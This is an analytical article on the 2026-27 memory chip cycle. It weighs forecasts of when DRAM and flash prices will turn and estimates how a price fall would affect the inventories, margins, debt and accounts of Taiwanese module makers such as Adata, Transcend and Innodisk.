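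TrendForce was late to forecast the turn in flash prices. In July TrendForce (2026) expected flash supply to stay tight until the second half of 2027, and at the end of September it forecast that contract prices would rise 15% to 20% in the fourth quarter. By 2 December it expected only a slight rise in the average selling price that quarter, according to UDN's *最新記憶體產業研究！全產品漲價助攻 Kioxia重回全球排名第三*. The two measures are not quite the same, because the average selling price also depends on which products the producers sell. Even so, in four months TrendForce had moved its forecast of the turn about half a year earlier. If its DRAM forecast is too late by the same amount, DRAM prices would start to fall in the middle of 2027 instead of early 2028.

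Module makers sell some of the flash products with the weakest markets. By the autumn, shops could not sell memory cards, USB drives and retail SSDs at prices that covered the record cost of NAND wafers. Module makers had become cautious about buying more, according to UDN's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%*. In that forecast, price rises were speeding up only for enterprise SSDs. Adata had only just begun to ship small quantities of its own enterprise products.

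Adata's chairman, Simon Chen, accepts much of this. Chen told 聯合新聞網 in late November that the six or seven large flash suppliers had recently been delivering more and demand had not caught up. Chen expects flash prices to waver, then steady after the second quarter of 2027 if companies buy more enterprise SSDs. Chen thinks DRAM will stay short at least until the middle of the year and probably through the second half.

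DRAM made up 70.2% of Adata's sales in October, according to UDN's *威剛Q4營收將略減*. In the spring it had made up only 55% of the company's stock. If the NT$50 billion of stock in the third quarter was still split that way, and DRAM and flash earn similar margins, the DRAM would last less than four months and the flash about seven. Adata would then be selling its flash until about the end of April 2027, through most of the weak period that its chairman expects. Adata may have changed the mix since the spring, as would be likely if it expected the downturn by then.

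K.S. Pua of Phison disagrees about flash. DIGITIMES (2026) reported that Pua expects AI demand to surge after the Lunar New Year holiday in February, and that Phison has secured 70% of the NAND flash it needs for 2027. Producers have committed about half their 2027 flash capacity under long-term agreements. Those agreements will support the sales of producers such as Samsung, but a module maker's customers can still buy elsewhere if flash gets cheaper on the open market.

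### What module makers expect for DRAM

On 5 August, Transcend's chairman, Peter Shu, thought shortages and price rises might last until the end of 2027. By 9 November, Shu expected DRAM and flash prices to level off, with little room for further rises but little chance of a fall. Shu was still worried about supply and said that DRAM deliveries could halve in 2027.

Other module makers gave similar warnings. Apacer's chief executive, C.K. Chang, expected price rises to moderate, but the company warned that DRAM supply could fall by 70% in 2027 (Han, 2026, *Memory module maker Apacer warns 2027 DRAM supply could fall 70%*). In October, industry sources expected the leading producers' supply to shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two or three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*).

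These figures make sense as forecasts of what will be left for module makers and other small buyers. They cannot describe the whole DRAM market, because TrendForce expects clear growth in total output every year to 2028. In 2026 the producers delivered the quantities they had agreed with PC makers and module makers. But they have been moving capacity to server memory, and TrendForce thinks the supply of PC DRAM may shrink in 2027.

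A smaller supply of PC memory supports its price only if people still want to buy PCs. Phone and PC shipments had fallen by about 20% by the third quarter, according to TechRadar. Adata expected its sales to slip in the fourth quarter because customers were cautious about year-end stock, though it described this as seasonal and still predicted a wider DRAM shortage in 2027. If PC makers and module makers get half as many chips, those with stock will do well unless their customers also want half as many, in which case the stock will be worth no more than before.

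### When new factories open

New DRAM factories will probably do little to lower prices before 2028. Several producers plan to open new capacity in 2027, but building the factories and installing machines will delay most of the increase until the second half of the year, and turning a wafer into finished chips takes months. Large quantities of chips should arrive in 2028, according to TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027* (2026). In TrendForce's base case, prices start falling in the first quarter of 2028.

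In August Shu gave UDN a similar estimate for the Chinese producer CXMT, which was raising money on the stock market. Shu said new plants would take CXMT at least two years, so it could add little to supply in the next year to year and a half. That is long enough for module makers to sell the stock they held in late 2026 and several batches after it.

Upgrading existing factories, which caused the glut of 2010, can add supply sooner than building new ones. TrendForce expects the output of consumer DRAM, the kind in televisions and network equipment, to grow substantially in 2027, though it will stay below its 2024 level. Shu's two-year figure applies only to factories CXMT has yet to build, and the company was already filling others with machines.

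New capacity will reach the flash market sooner. Chinese producers in particular are expanding, according to Circuits Assembly, and the other producers are moving to chips with more layers of memory cells, so each wafer provides more storage.

### Whether stockpiling inflated demand

Buyers who expect producers to fill only part of their orders have a reason to order more than they need. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, a 1997 paper by Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang, calls this the rationing game. It is one of the paper's four explanations for the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more the further a company is from the final customer.

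Large module makers were getting only 30% to 50% of the chips they asked for in January 2026, according to a report that TrendForce summarised. A buyer that needs 100 chips and gets 40% of what it asks for has to ask for 250. If it starts getting 60%, it has to ask for only 167, so its orders fall by a third even though it still needs 100 chips.

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang suggested that suppliers share out scarce goods by past sales instead of current orders. Memory producers seem to do something similar. In February TrendForce described them allocating capacity by what they thought customers really needed. Long-term agreements also discourage inflated orders if the buyer has to take and pay for everything it ordered. So the padding in memory orders may be smaller than the low delivery rates suggest.

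Chips that buyers took but did not use threaten prices more than padded orders, which leave no stock behind, because buyers can use those chips instead of ordering more. Lee Min-hee, an analyst at the South Korean brokerage BNK Investment & Securities, thinks buyers have a lot of unused chips. Lee estimates that DRAM demand will grow by 24% in 2026 and producers' shipments by 38%, according to Infobae. Lee expects customers and distributors to start using up the excess in the second or third quarter of 2027, and prices of PC memory and SSDs to fall significantly from the second half of that year.

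If buyers used everything the producers shipped in 2025, Lee's figures imply that they added about six weeks of consumption to their stocks in 2026. At that year's average price, this is roughly $70 billion of DRAM. But some buyers began the year with too little. PC makers' stocks were shrinking in early 2026, so part of the increase only brought them back to normal.

The 38% figure may also be too high. Counterpoint put growth in third-quarter shipments at 4%, which would come to about 17% over four quarters if that pace was typical of the year. Lee expects output to grow by only 50% over the three years from the end of 2025, so a 38% rise in the first year would leave little growth for the other two.

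TrendForce estimated that DRAM supply in 2026 was 1% to 2% short of demand and expected the gap to widen in 2027. Both estimates could be right if TrendForce counts purchases for stock as demand. Its *Global Memory Supply-Demand Divergence* (2026) lists "defensive stockpiling" by DRAM buyers among its themes. The shortage is also very small beside a fourfold rise in price, and buyers could have closed it by cutting their purchases for stock by about 2% of total demand.

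Phone makers have some room to buy less and use up their stock. Buyers of the DRAM used in phones held 12 to 14 weeks' supply in the third quarter and were in less of a hurry to agree on prices, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26*. If they went from 13 weeks back to eight over half a year, their orders would drop by about a fifth even with phone sales unchanged. Producers' stocks were at historic lows in the second quarter, Evertiq reported, so they had little to sell off.

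Transcend's stock affects the market in the same way whether or not the company is holding chips back for a better price, which it denies. Chips in its inventory count as sold by the producer but have not reached anyone who will use them.

TeamGroup's sales fell by 16% from the first quarter to the second. TrendForce expected DRAM contract prices to rise by about 60% in the second quarter, so TeamGroup probably sold far fewer chips. It may have been short of chips or held some back, or its customers may have bought less because of the price.

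### How much of the stock module makers hold

The Taiwanese module makers are too small to have caused the shortage or to end it. Global DRAM revenue was $192.6 billion in the third quarter. Samsung's flash revenue was $28 billion, 27.9% of the market, so total flash revenue was about $100 billion. Producers therefore sold about $3.2 billion of memory a day.

Adata's stock of NT$50 billion, Transcend's NT$20 billion and GoldKey's NT$5 billion total about $2.3 billion, less than a day's sales. Even if TeamGroup, Apacer, Innodisk and Silicon Power each held as much as Transcend, the seven together would have about a day and a half's worth. The three Chinese module makers' stock of 81.5 billion yuan is worth about $11.6 billion at 7 yuan to the dollar, or between three and four days' sales. These totals exclude Kingston, the largest module maker, which could well hold more than all the Taiwanese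 companies combined.

Module makers and distributors have more influence on spot prices, because so little memory is traded there. If several of them sell at once, spot prices can drop quickly, as they did in China in the spring. But if BNK is right about $70 billion of extra DRAM, most of it must belong to cloud companies and PC and phone makers, and a module maker can't know when they will start to use it.

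Whether memory prices hold depends most on cloud companies. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that the largest of them would raise their capital spending by 50% in 2027 and spend 68% of it on memory, up from 47% in 2026. For every $100 they spent in 2026, they would spend $150 in 2027. Spending on memory would rise from $47 to $102, while spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall from $53 to $48 during the biggest expansion in their history.

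TrendForce's estimate that memory would take up two-thirds of cloud companies' budgets is hard to believe, and it dates from August, before TrendForce cut its revenue forecasts. Some cloud companies were already spending more cash than their businesses brought in. If they refuse to spend that much of their budgets on memory, they can order less, use the stock they have or press for lower prices. Any of these would make prices fall sooner.

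A module maker is small enough to sell its stock without affecting prices much, if it starts in time. A maker with four months' supply would have to stop buying by the beginning of September 2027 to sell everything before prices fall in TrendForce's base case. It would have to stop by June in the pessimistic case, and by about March on BNK's forecast.

In practice, Adata could not stop buying chips completely. It needs them to serve its customers, and a buyer that turns down its allocation may not get one in the next shortage. Adata's long-term agreements could make cutting purchases even harder. If it must take the agreed quantities in 2027 regardless of demand, its stock could grow just when it wants to hold less, although the chips would arrive at the new, lower price.

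## What early buying did to profits and what a price fall would cost

Adata, Transcend, Innodisk and TeamGroup together earned about NT$93 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than three times the NT$28 billion that the seven companies in the May report planned to raise. Much of that profit came from chips they had bought before prices rose.

Press reports give two figures for Adata's part of the total, and both are correct. According to 聯合新聞網's *威剛財報／前三季賺336億元EPS衝破百元大關、明年DRAM缺貨更嚴重* (2026), Adata made a net profit of NT$33.65 billion, of which NT$32.55 billion belonged to its own shareholders and NT$1.1 billion to outside shareholders in its subsidiaries. Adata calculates earnings per share from the NT$32.55 billion figure, and the table below uses it too.

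Adata's first-quarter results come from ADATA (2026). Innodisk's come from its half-year accounts, Innodisk (2026), and from 聯合新聞網's *宜鼎財報／AI伺服器推升第3季獲利年增逾13倍、EPS 93.09元 再創新高* (2026). Transcend's come from 理財周刊's *記憶體超級循環爆發 創見(2451)上半年豪賺46.63元 244元至330元區間操作* (2026) and 聯合新聞網's *創見前三季稅後純益269.4億元 EPS62.74元同創歷年新高* (2026). TeamGroup's come from 聯合新聞網's *十銓前三季EPS衝90.95元 執行長看記憶體缺貨恐延續至2028年* (2026) and its half-year figures in UDN. Results for quarters reported only as part of a longer period are calculated by subtraction.

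**Results by quarter, 2026 (NT$ billion)**

| Company | Quarter | Sales | Gross margin | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adata | First | 26.1 | 55.7% | 9.5 |
| | Second | 38.1 | 42.1% | 10.4 |
| | Third | 53.0 | 35.9% | 12.6 |
| Transcend | First | 13.6 | 76.4% | 8.1 |
| | Second | 18.8 | 77.0% | 11.9 |
| | Third | 16.1 | About 55% (estimate) | 6.9 |
| Innodisk | First | 13.2 | 59.1% | 5.5 |
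| | Second | 22.4 | 65.0% | 10.4 |
| | Third | 25.9 | 49.5% | 9.1 |
| TeamGroup | First | 9.0 | 40.2% for the half-year | 2.3 |
| | Second | 7.6 | | 2.4 |
| | Third | 10.1 | 49.3% | 3.6 |

Silicon Power earned NT$1.72 a share in one month early in 2026, after a loss in the same period of 2025, according to 聯合新聞網's *不甩美光重摔！記憶體模組「爆發式 EPS」吸金 威剛、十銓等逆勢突圍*.

### How cheap stock lifts margins, and why the effect fades

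Suppose a module costs $9 to make at today's chip prices and sells for $10, a gross margin of 10%. If memory prices change after the company buys the chips but before it sells the module, the cost stays at $9 and only the selling price changes.

| Change in price while the company holds the chips | Selling price | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Rises fourfold | $40 | 77.5% |
| Doubles | $20 | 55% |
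| Rises 50% | $15 | 40% |
| Rises 20% | $12 | 25% |
| No change | $10 | 10% |
| Falls 10% | $9 | 0% |
| Falls 30% | $7 | −29% |

The margin shrinks even if prices only level off, because the company uses up its cheap chips and replaces them at the new price. Its margin then returns to 10%. To keep a margin of 55%, it would need prices to double again during every holding period.

Adata's gross margin fell by 20 percentage points between the first and third quarters, as growth in DRAM contract prices slowed from nearly 100% to about 20%. In March, analysts told 聯合新聞網 that Adata's large inventory of low-priced chips was directly producing high margins. The company had earned NT$3.5 billion in January, equal to nearly half its profit for all of 2025.

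Adata's gross profit rose from NT$14.5 billion in the first quarter to NT$19.0 billion in the third despite the lower margin, because its sales doubled. Innodisk's sales grew by 15% from the second quarter to the third, but its gross profit fell by 12%, from NT$14.6 billion to NT$12.8 billion.

Innodisk's margin was 28% in the first half of 2025, higher than Adata's, because industrial customers pay more for testing and support. If prices doubled and costs stayed the same, that margin would rise to 64%, about what the company reported for the second quarter of 2026.

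Transcend had the highest margins of the four. In the first half of the year, it earned NT$32.4 billion in sales on goods that had cost it about NT$7.5 billion. 理財周刊 named low-cost inventory as one of the reasons, along with strong sales of server SSDs and strong sales to industrial customers. In July the magazine set a price target of NT$330 for the shares, which were then at NT$261.5, though it mentioned market worries that such margins could not last.

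The second quarter's high gross margins probably didn't last beyond June. Transcend's third-quarter sales fell by 14.6% from the second quarter, and its net profit fell by 41.8%. If it paid tax at 20%, kept its running costs steady and had no large gains or losses outside its main business, its third-quarter gross margin was about 55%. That is still excellent, but it is about 20 points lower than in the second quarter, even though contract prices kept rising.

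TeamGroup's margin rose instead, from about 40% in the first half to 49% in the third quarter. The company credits larger memory capacities per device and more high-end products, and it was also selling more to businesses. The margin may also have risen because TeamGroup's selling prices caught up late, as it had been averaging its costs to spare long-term customers the full price increase. It also sold little in the second quarter, which would have left it with more of its older chips to sell in the third. Its results show that margins can recover for a quarter while the industry's price rises are slowing.

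#### How much of Adata's profit was a windfall

Adata made a gross profit of NT$49.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026 on goods that had cost it NT$67.6 billion. Its gross margin in the same months of 2025 was 19.04%, according to 聯合新聞網's *威剛財報／飆出史上最強第3季 四項創新高、1個股本提前入袋* (2025). At that margin, the goods sold in 2026 would have brought in a gross profit of about NT$16 billion.

The difference is nearly NT$34 billion before tax, or about two-thirds of the gross profit. Some of it may come from better products, but most must come from rising prices. The early buying therefore earned far more than the interest on any loan could have cost. Innodisk, for example, had finance costs of NT$67 million in the first half of 2026 and an operating profit of NT$20.0 billion.

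### Stock, cash and debt

A company can survive a large loss on its inventory if it has enough equity to absorb the loss and enough cash to keep paying its bills. The table gives the latest figures for the three companies with the most inventory, though not all the figures are from the same date.

**Latest balance-sheet figures (NT$ billion)**

| Company | Stock | Cash | Bank borrowings | Equity |
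|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adata | More than 50 (third quarter) | 4.3 (2025) | 21.4 (2025) | About 52 |
| Transcend | More than 20 (August) | About 20 (May) | None (May) | – |
| Innodisk | 14.8 (June) | 9.5 (June) | 5.3 (June) | 23.5 (June) |

#### Innodisk

Innodisk, whose accounts are the most detailed, made a net profit of NT$15.9 billion in the first half of the year, but its operations brought in only NT$0.9 billion of cash. Its inventory nearly tripled, from NT$5.4 billion to NT$14.8 billion, and its customers' unpaid bills grew fivefold to NT$16.7 billion. Those bills equaled about 68 days of second-quarter sales, which suggests that industrial buyers take about two months to pay.

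Innodisk took out NT$8.1 billion of short-term loans in those six months and repaid NT$4.9 billion. It also recorded NT$3.77 billion of new financing under other liabilities and referred readers to its note on events after 30 June. This financing probably came from the convertible bond it was planning in May. If so, bidders paid about 126% of the NT$3 billion face value, and Innodisk's total debt was NT$9.1 billion, slightly less than its cash.

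Innodisk needed part of that cash to pay taxes and dividends. At the end of June, it owed NT$4.0 billion in profit tax, up from NT$0.4 billion six months earlier, and NT$1.6 billion in cash dividends that it had declared but not yet paid.

#### Transcend

Transcend is the least exposed to pressure from lenders because it had no borrowings in May. At the end of September 2025 it owed about NT$1.7 billion due within a year, about half of it to suppliers, and had total assets of NT$21.5 billion, according to Transcend (2025). Its profits since then have exceeded the amount it owed.

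Transcend may take a long time to sell its stock, though. At the third quarter's estimated cost of sales, NT$20 billion of chips would last about eight months, compared with four and a half months for Adata's stock. The true figure is probably lower, because Transcend was still selling chips it had bought cheaply, while its newer ones cost more. The same amount of money therefore buys fewer of the chips in stock than of those already sold. Adata's figure is too high for the same reason, but by less, because its margin had already fallen further.

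#### Adata

Adata's equity was about NT$52 billion, based on the book value of NT$147.37 a share and the 356 million shares that 鉅亨網 listed in December. Its debt is harder to establish because the loan announcements give borrowing limits but not how much the company has drawn.

Simply Wall St's *ADATA Technology Balance Sheet Health* lists debt of NT$21.4 billion, total liabilities of NT$29.1 billion and equity of NT$15.6 billion. The page is undated, but its figures appear to come from 2025, before the record profits. Adata later needed roughly NT$22 billion beyond its profits to fund larger inventories and cover sales that customers had not yet paid for. If it borrowed all of that, its debt was about NT$43 billion by the end of September 2026.

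On those figures, Adata's debt doubled while its equity more than tripled, so debt would have fallen from 138% of equity to about 83%. That made the company less dependent on debt, provided that its chip inventory is worth what it cost. The inventory is valued at nearly as much as the equity, so a bank assessing the 83% ratio still has to judge memory prices.

### When a price fall reaches the accounts

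Under IAS 2, an international accounting standard, Taiwanese companies must value their inventory at cost or net realisable value, whichever is lower. Net realisable value is the expected selling price minus the costs of finishing and selling the goods.

Suppose a chip cost $15, the finished module sells for $18, and assembly and selling cost $2. The net realisable value is $16, so the chip stays in the accounts at $15. If the module's price drops to $11, the net realisable value drops to $9, and the company has to book a $6 loss in the quarter when prices fell, even if it doesn't sell the chip until later. When it does sell the module for $11, it makes neither a profit nor a loss.

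If the price recovers before the sale, the company reverses the write-down, but only up to the original $15. A company can't value unsold chips above cost, so Adata's NT$50 billion is close to what it paid for its chips, and in a rising market they are worth more.

The rule also makes write-downs a late warning. If stock would sell at a 36% margin, a 30% price fall wipes out most of the expected profit but leads to no write-down, because the stock still sells for more than it cost. Trouble at a module maker would therefore show in its gross margin before it led to write-downs.

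Under its accounting policy, Innodisk calculates inventory cost as a weighted average, so each delivery of more expensive chips raises the recorded cost of the cheaper ones already in stock, and the benefit of early buying fades gradually. It also compares cost with net realisable value item by item, so a gain on one product can't offset a loss on another.

That second detail probably explains why Innodisk booked NT$685 million of losses from writing down stock in the first half of 2026, even though memory prices were soaring. A general price rise does not help a company sell a module that its customers no longer want. The same detail means that a drop in flash prices could cause write-downs at Adata, which held 45% of its stock in flash memory in the spring, while its DRAM is still very profitable.

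Stock that a customer has already ordered at a fixed price is an exception. The company compares the stock's cost with the agreed price, not the market price, so a fall in the market price does not cause a write-down unless the order loses money. The company loses this protection if the customer cancels or demands a discount.

### A price fall and NT$50 billion of stock

The next table is an illustration based on Adata's stock of about NT$50 billion. The result depends on how much prices fall and on the gross margin the stock would earn at today's prices, which differs in each row.

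**Gross profit or loss on stock that cost NT$50 billion (NT$ billion)**

| Gross margin at today's prices | What the stock would sell for today | Prices 10% lower | Prices 30% lower | Prices 50% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 78.1 | +20.3 | +4.7 | −10.9 |
| 20% | 62.5 | +6.3 | −6.3 | −18.8 |
| 10% | 55.6 | 0 | −11.1 | −22.2 |

In each row, the price fall that wipes out the gross profit equals the starting margin. Stock with a 36% margin breaks even if prices drop 36%, and stock with a 10% margin breaks even if they drop 10%.

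The 36% row uses Adata's third-quarter margin. That margin is too high for chips the company bought recently, because Adata earned it by selling chips it had bought earlier.

The 10% row is close to Adata's gross margin when memory prices were weak. That margin fell to 11.15% in the third quarter of 2021 as DRAM spot prices dropped, according to 鉅亨網's *二因素衝擊 威剛Q3純益季減97% 前三季仍賺近一股本*. A year later it was 12.32%, according to 鉅亨網's *威剛Q3營運落底回溫 純益季增近3倍 每股賺0.55元*. The 10% row would fit stock that Adata had just bought at full market price.

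The real stock in late 2026 was probably in between. If Adata sells its oldest chips first and takes four and a half months to sell its stock, the average chip in the warehouse has been there for a little over two months. Contract prices rose by perhaps 12% in that time. Such a rise would lift an ordinary margin of 10% to about 20%, as in the middle row.

#### Compared with Adata's profit and debt

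The worst result in the table, a loss of NT$22.2 billion, is about two-thirds of what Adata earned for its shareholders in nine months. It would cut the company's equity from about NT$52 billion to NT$30 billion, ignoring tax. That is still nearly double the equity Adata had in 2025, though anyone who bought the shares at their peak would lose money.

The banks would probably be safe too. In this worst case, selling the stock would bring in NT$27.8 billion, slightly less than the limit on the November loan. Customers also owed Adata about NT$35 billion, assuming they take two months to pay. Together these sums would cover the estimated NT$43 billion of debt and leave almost NT$20 billion for suppliers and other bills, though Adata would need months to collect the money.

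A loan condition could cause trouble sooner. If the banks capped total liabilities at 200% of equity, the limit after a loss of NT$22.2 billion would be about NT$60 billion. Adding the estimated NT$22 billion of new funding to the NT$29.1 billion of liabilities in 2025 gives NT$51 billion, but borrowing another NT$10 billion for chips in the winter would exceed the limit. Convertible bonds would make this worse, since holders would not swap them for shares after such a fall and the bonds would remain liabilities.

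Adata's nine-month profit protects the company by increasing its equity, but Adata has already spent the cash and can't use the profit to repay a bank until it sells its inventory.

Transcend and Innodisk would lose less. Under the harshest assumptions in the table, a company would lose 44% of what its stock cost. Innodisk would lose NT$6.6 billion on its June stock, less than its third-quarter profit. Transcend would lose about NT$8.9 billion, a third of its nine-month profit and less than half the cash it had in May.

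### How quickly the stock sells

The price falls in the table are averages for the whole stock, and a company that sells as prices drop gets more for the first chips than for the last. In 2018 and 2019 the contract price of a common DRAM chip fell by 65% in ten months, or about 10% a month. A company that sold its stock evenly over four and a half months of such a fall would get an average price about 20% below the starting price. If it started with the 20% margin in the middle row, it would roughly break even.

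If buyers held back and the stock took nine months to sell, the average price would be about 35% lower and the loss nearly NT$10 billion. Buyers tend to hold back when they expect prices to keep falling, so a slow sale is more likely when it would lose the most money.

Adata's monthly sales fell from an average of about NT$18.6 billion in July and August to NT$15.7 billion in September, then recovered to NT$17.1 billion in October, based on 聯合新聞網's *AI需求持續帶動記憶體缺貨 威剛10月營收再創歷史單月第三高* (2026) and the third-quarter total. These changes are small and do not point to a slump, even with the slightly weaker fourth quarter that Adata expected. At September's pace of sales, however, its inventory would last about five months.

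Quick stock turnover helped Adata in the 2022 downturn. Although memory prices were falling, the company made a net profit of NT$650 million in the first nine months of that year, 70% less than a year earlier. Its chairman, Simon Chen, said steady purchasing and a healthy stock level had eased the pressure from falling prices. This is reassuring about how Adata handles a downturn, but less so about its position by late 2026, after a year of building up stock.

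### Purchase commitments, running costs and tax

The table covers only chips that Adata already owns. If Adata has promised to buy more at a fixed price, it can also lose money on chips it has yet to receive. IAS 2 does not apply to those chips because they are not yet stock, but another accounting standard requires a company to record the expected loss if the contract has become loss-making.

Adata's long-term agreements don't fix the price, so they expose it to less risk from a price fall than Biwin's two-year flash contract, which fixes both price and quantity. If flash prices halved after Biwin had received half of its $1.86 billion order, it would pay about $465 million more than the market price for the rest. Adata could still lose money on chips ordered at one quarter's price and delivered as prices fell.

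Gross profit also has to cover running costs such as salaries, marketing and research. At Adata, these were about NT$3.7 billion in the third quarter, or NT$5.6 billion over the four and a half months it would take to sell the stock. They would turn the table's gross profit of NT$4.7 billion, which assumes a 36% margin and a 30% price fall, into an operating loss of about NT$0.9 billion. Running costs would probably fall too, because they are likely to include bonuses that depend on profit. Innodisk's running costs nearly tripled in a year as its profits rose sharply.

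TeamGroup is adding running costs with a factory in New Taipei City. It has bought the site and expects to increase its capacity by about half when production starts in the second quarter of 2027. Its chief executive, Gerry Chen, sees no chance of prices falling that year. If prices do fall, TeamGroup will be opening new lines as customers become more cautious.

Tax relief would eventually soften a loss, but tax payments might first worsen Adata's cash position. At a 20% tax rate, a loss of NT$22.2 billion could save Adata up to NT$4.4 billion, provided it had enough profit in the same year or later to set the loss against. But Taiwanese companies pay most of the tax on a year's profit the following May, and they can't reclaim it if they make a loss the next year. Adata would owe about NT$8 billion on its operating profit for the first nine months of 2026. If memory prices dropped in the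 spring of 2027, that tax would be due while Adata was still trying to sell the chips it had paid the most for.
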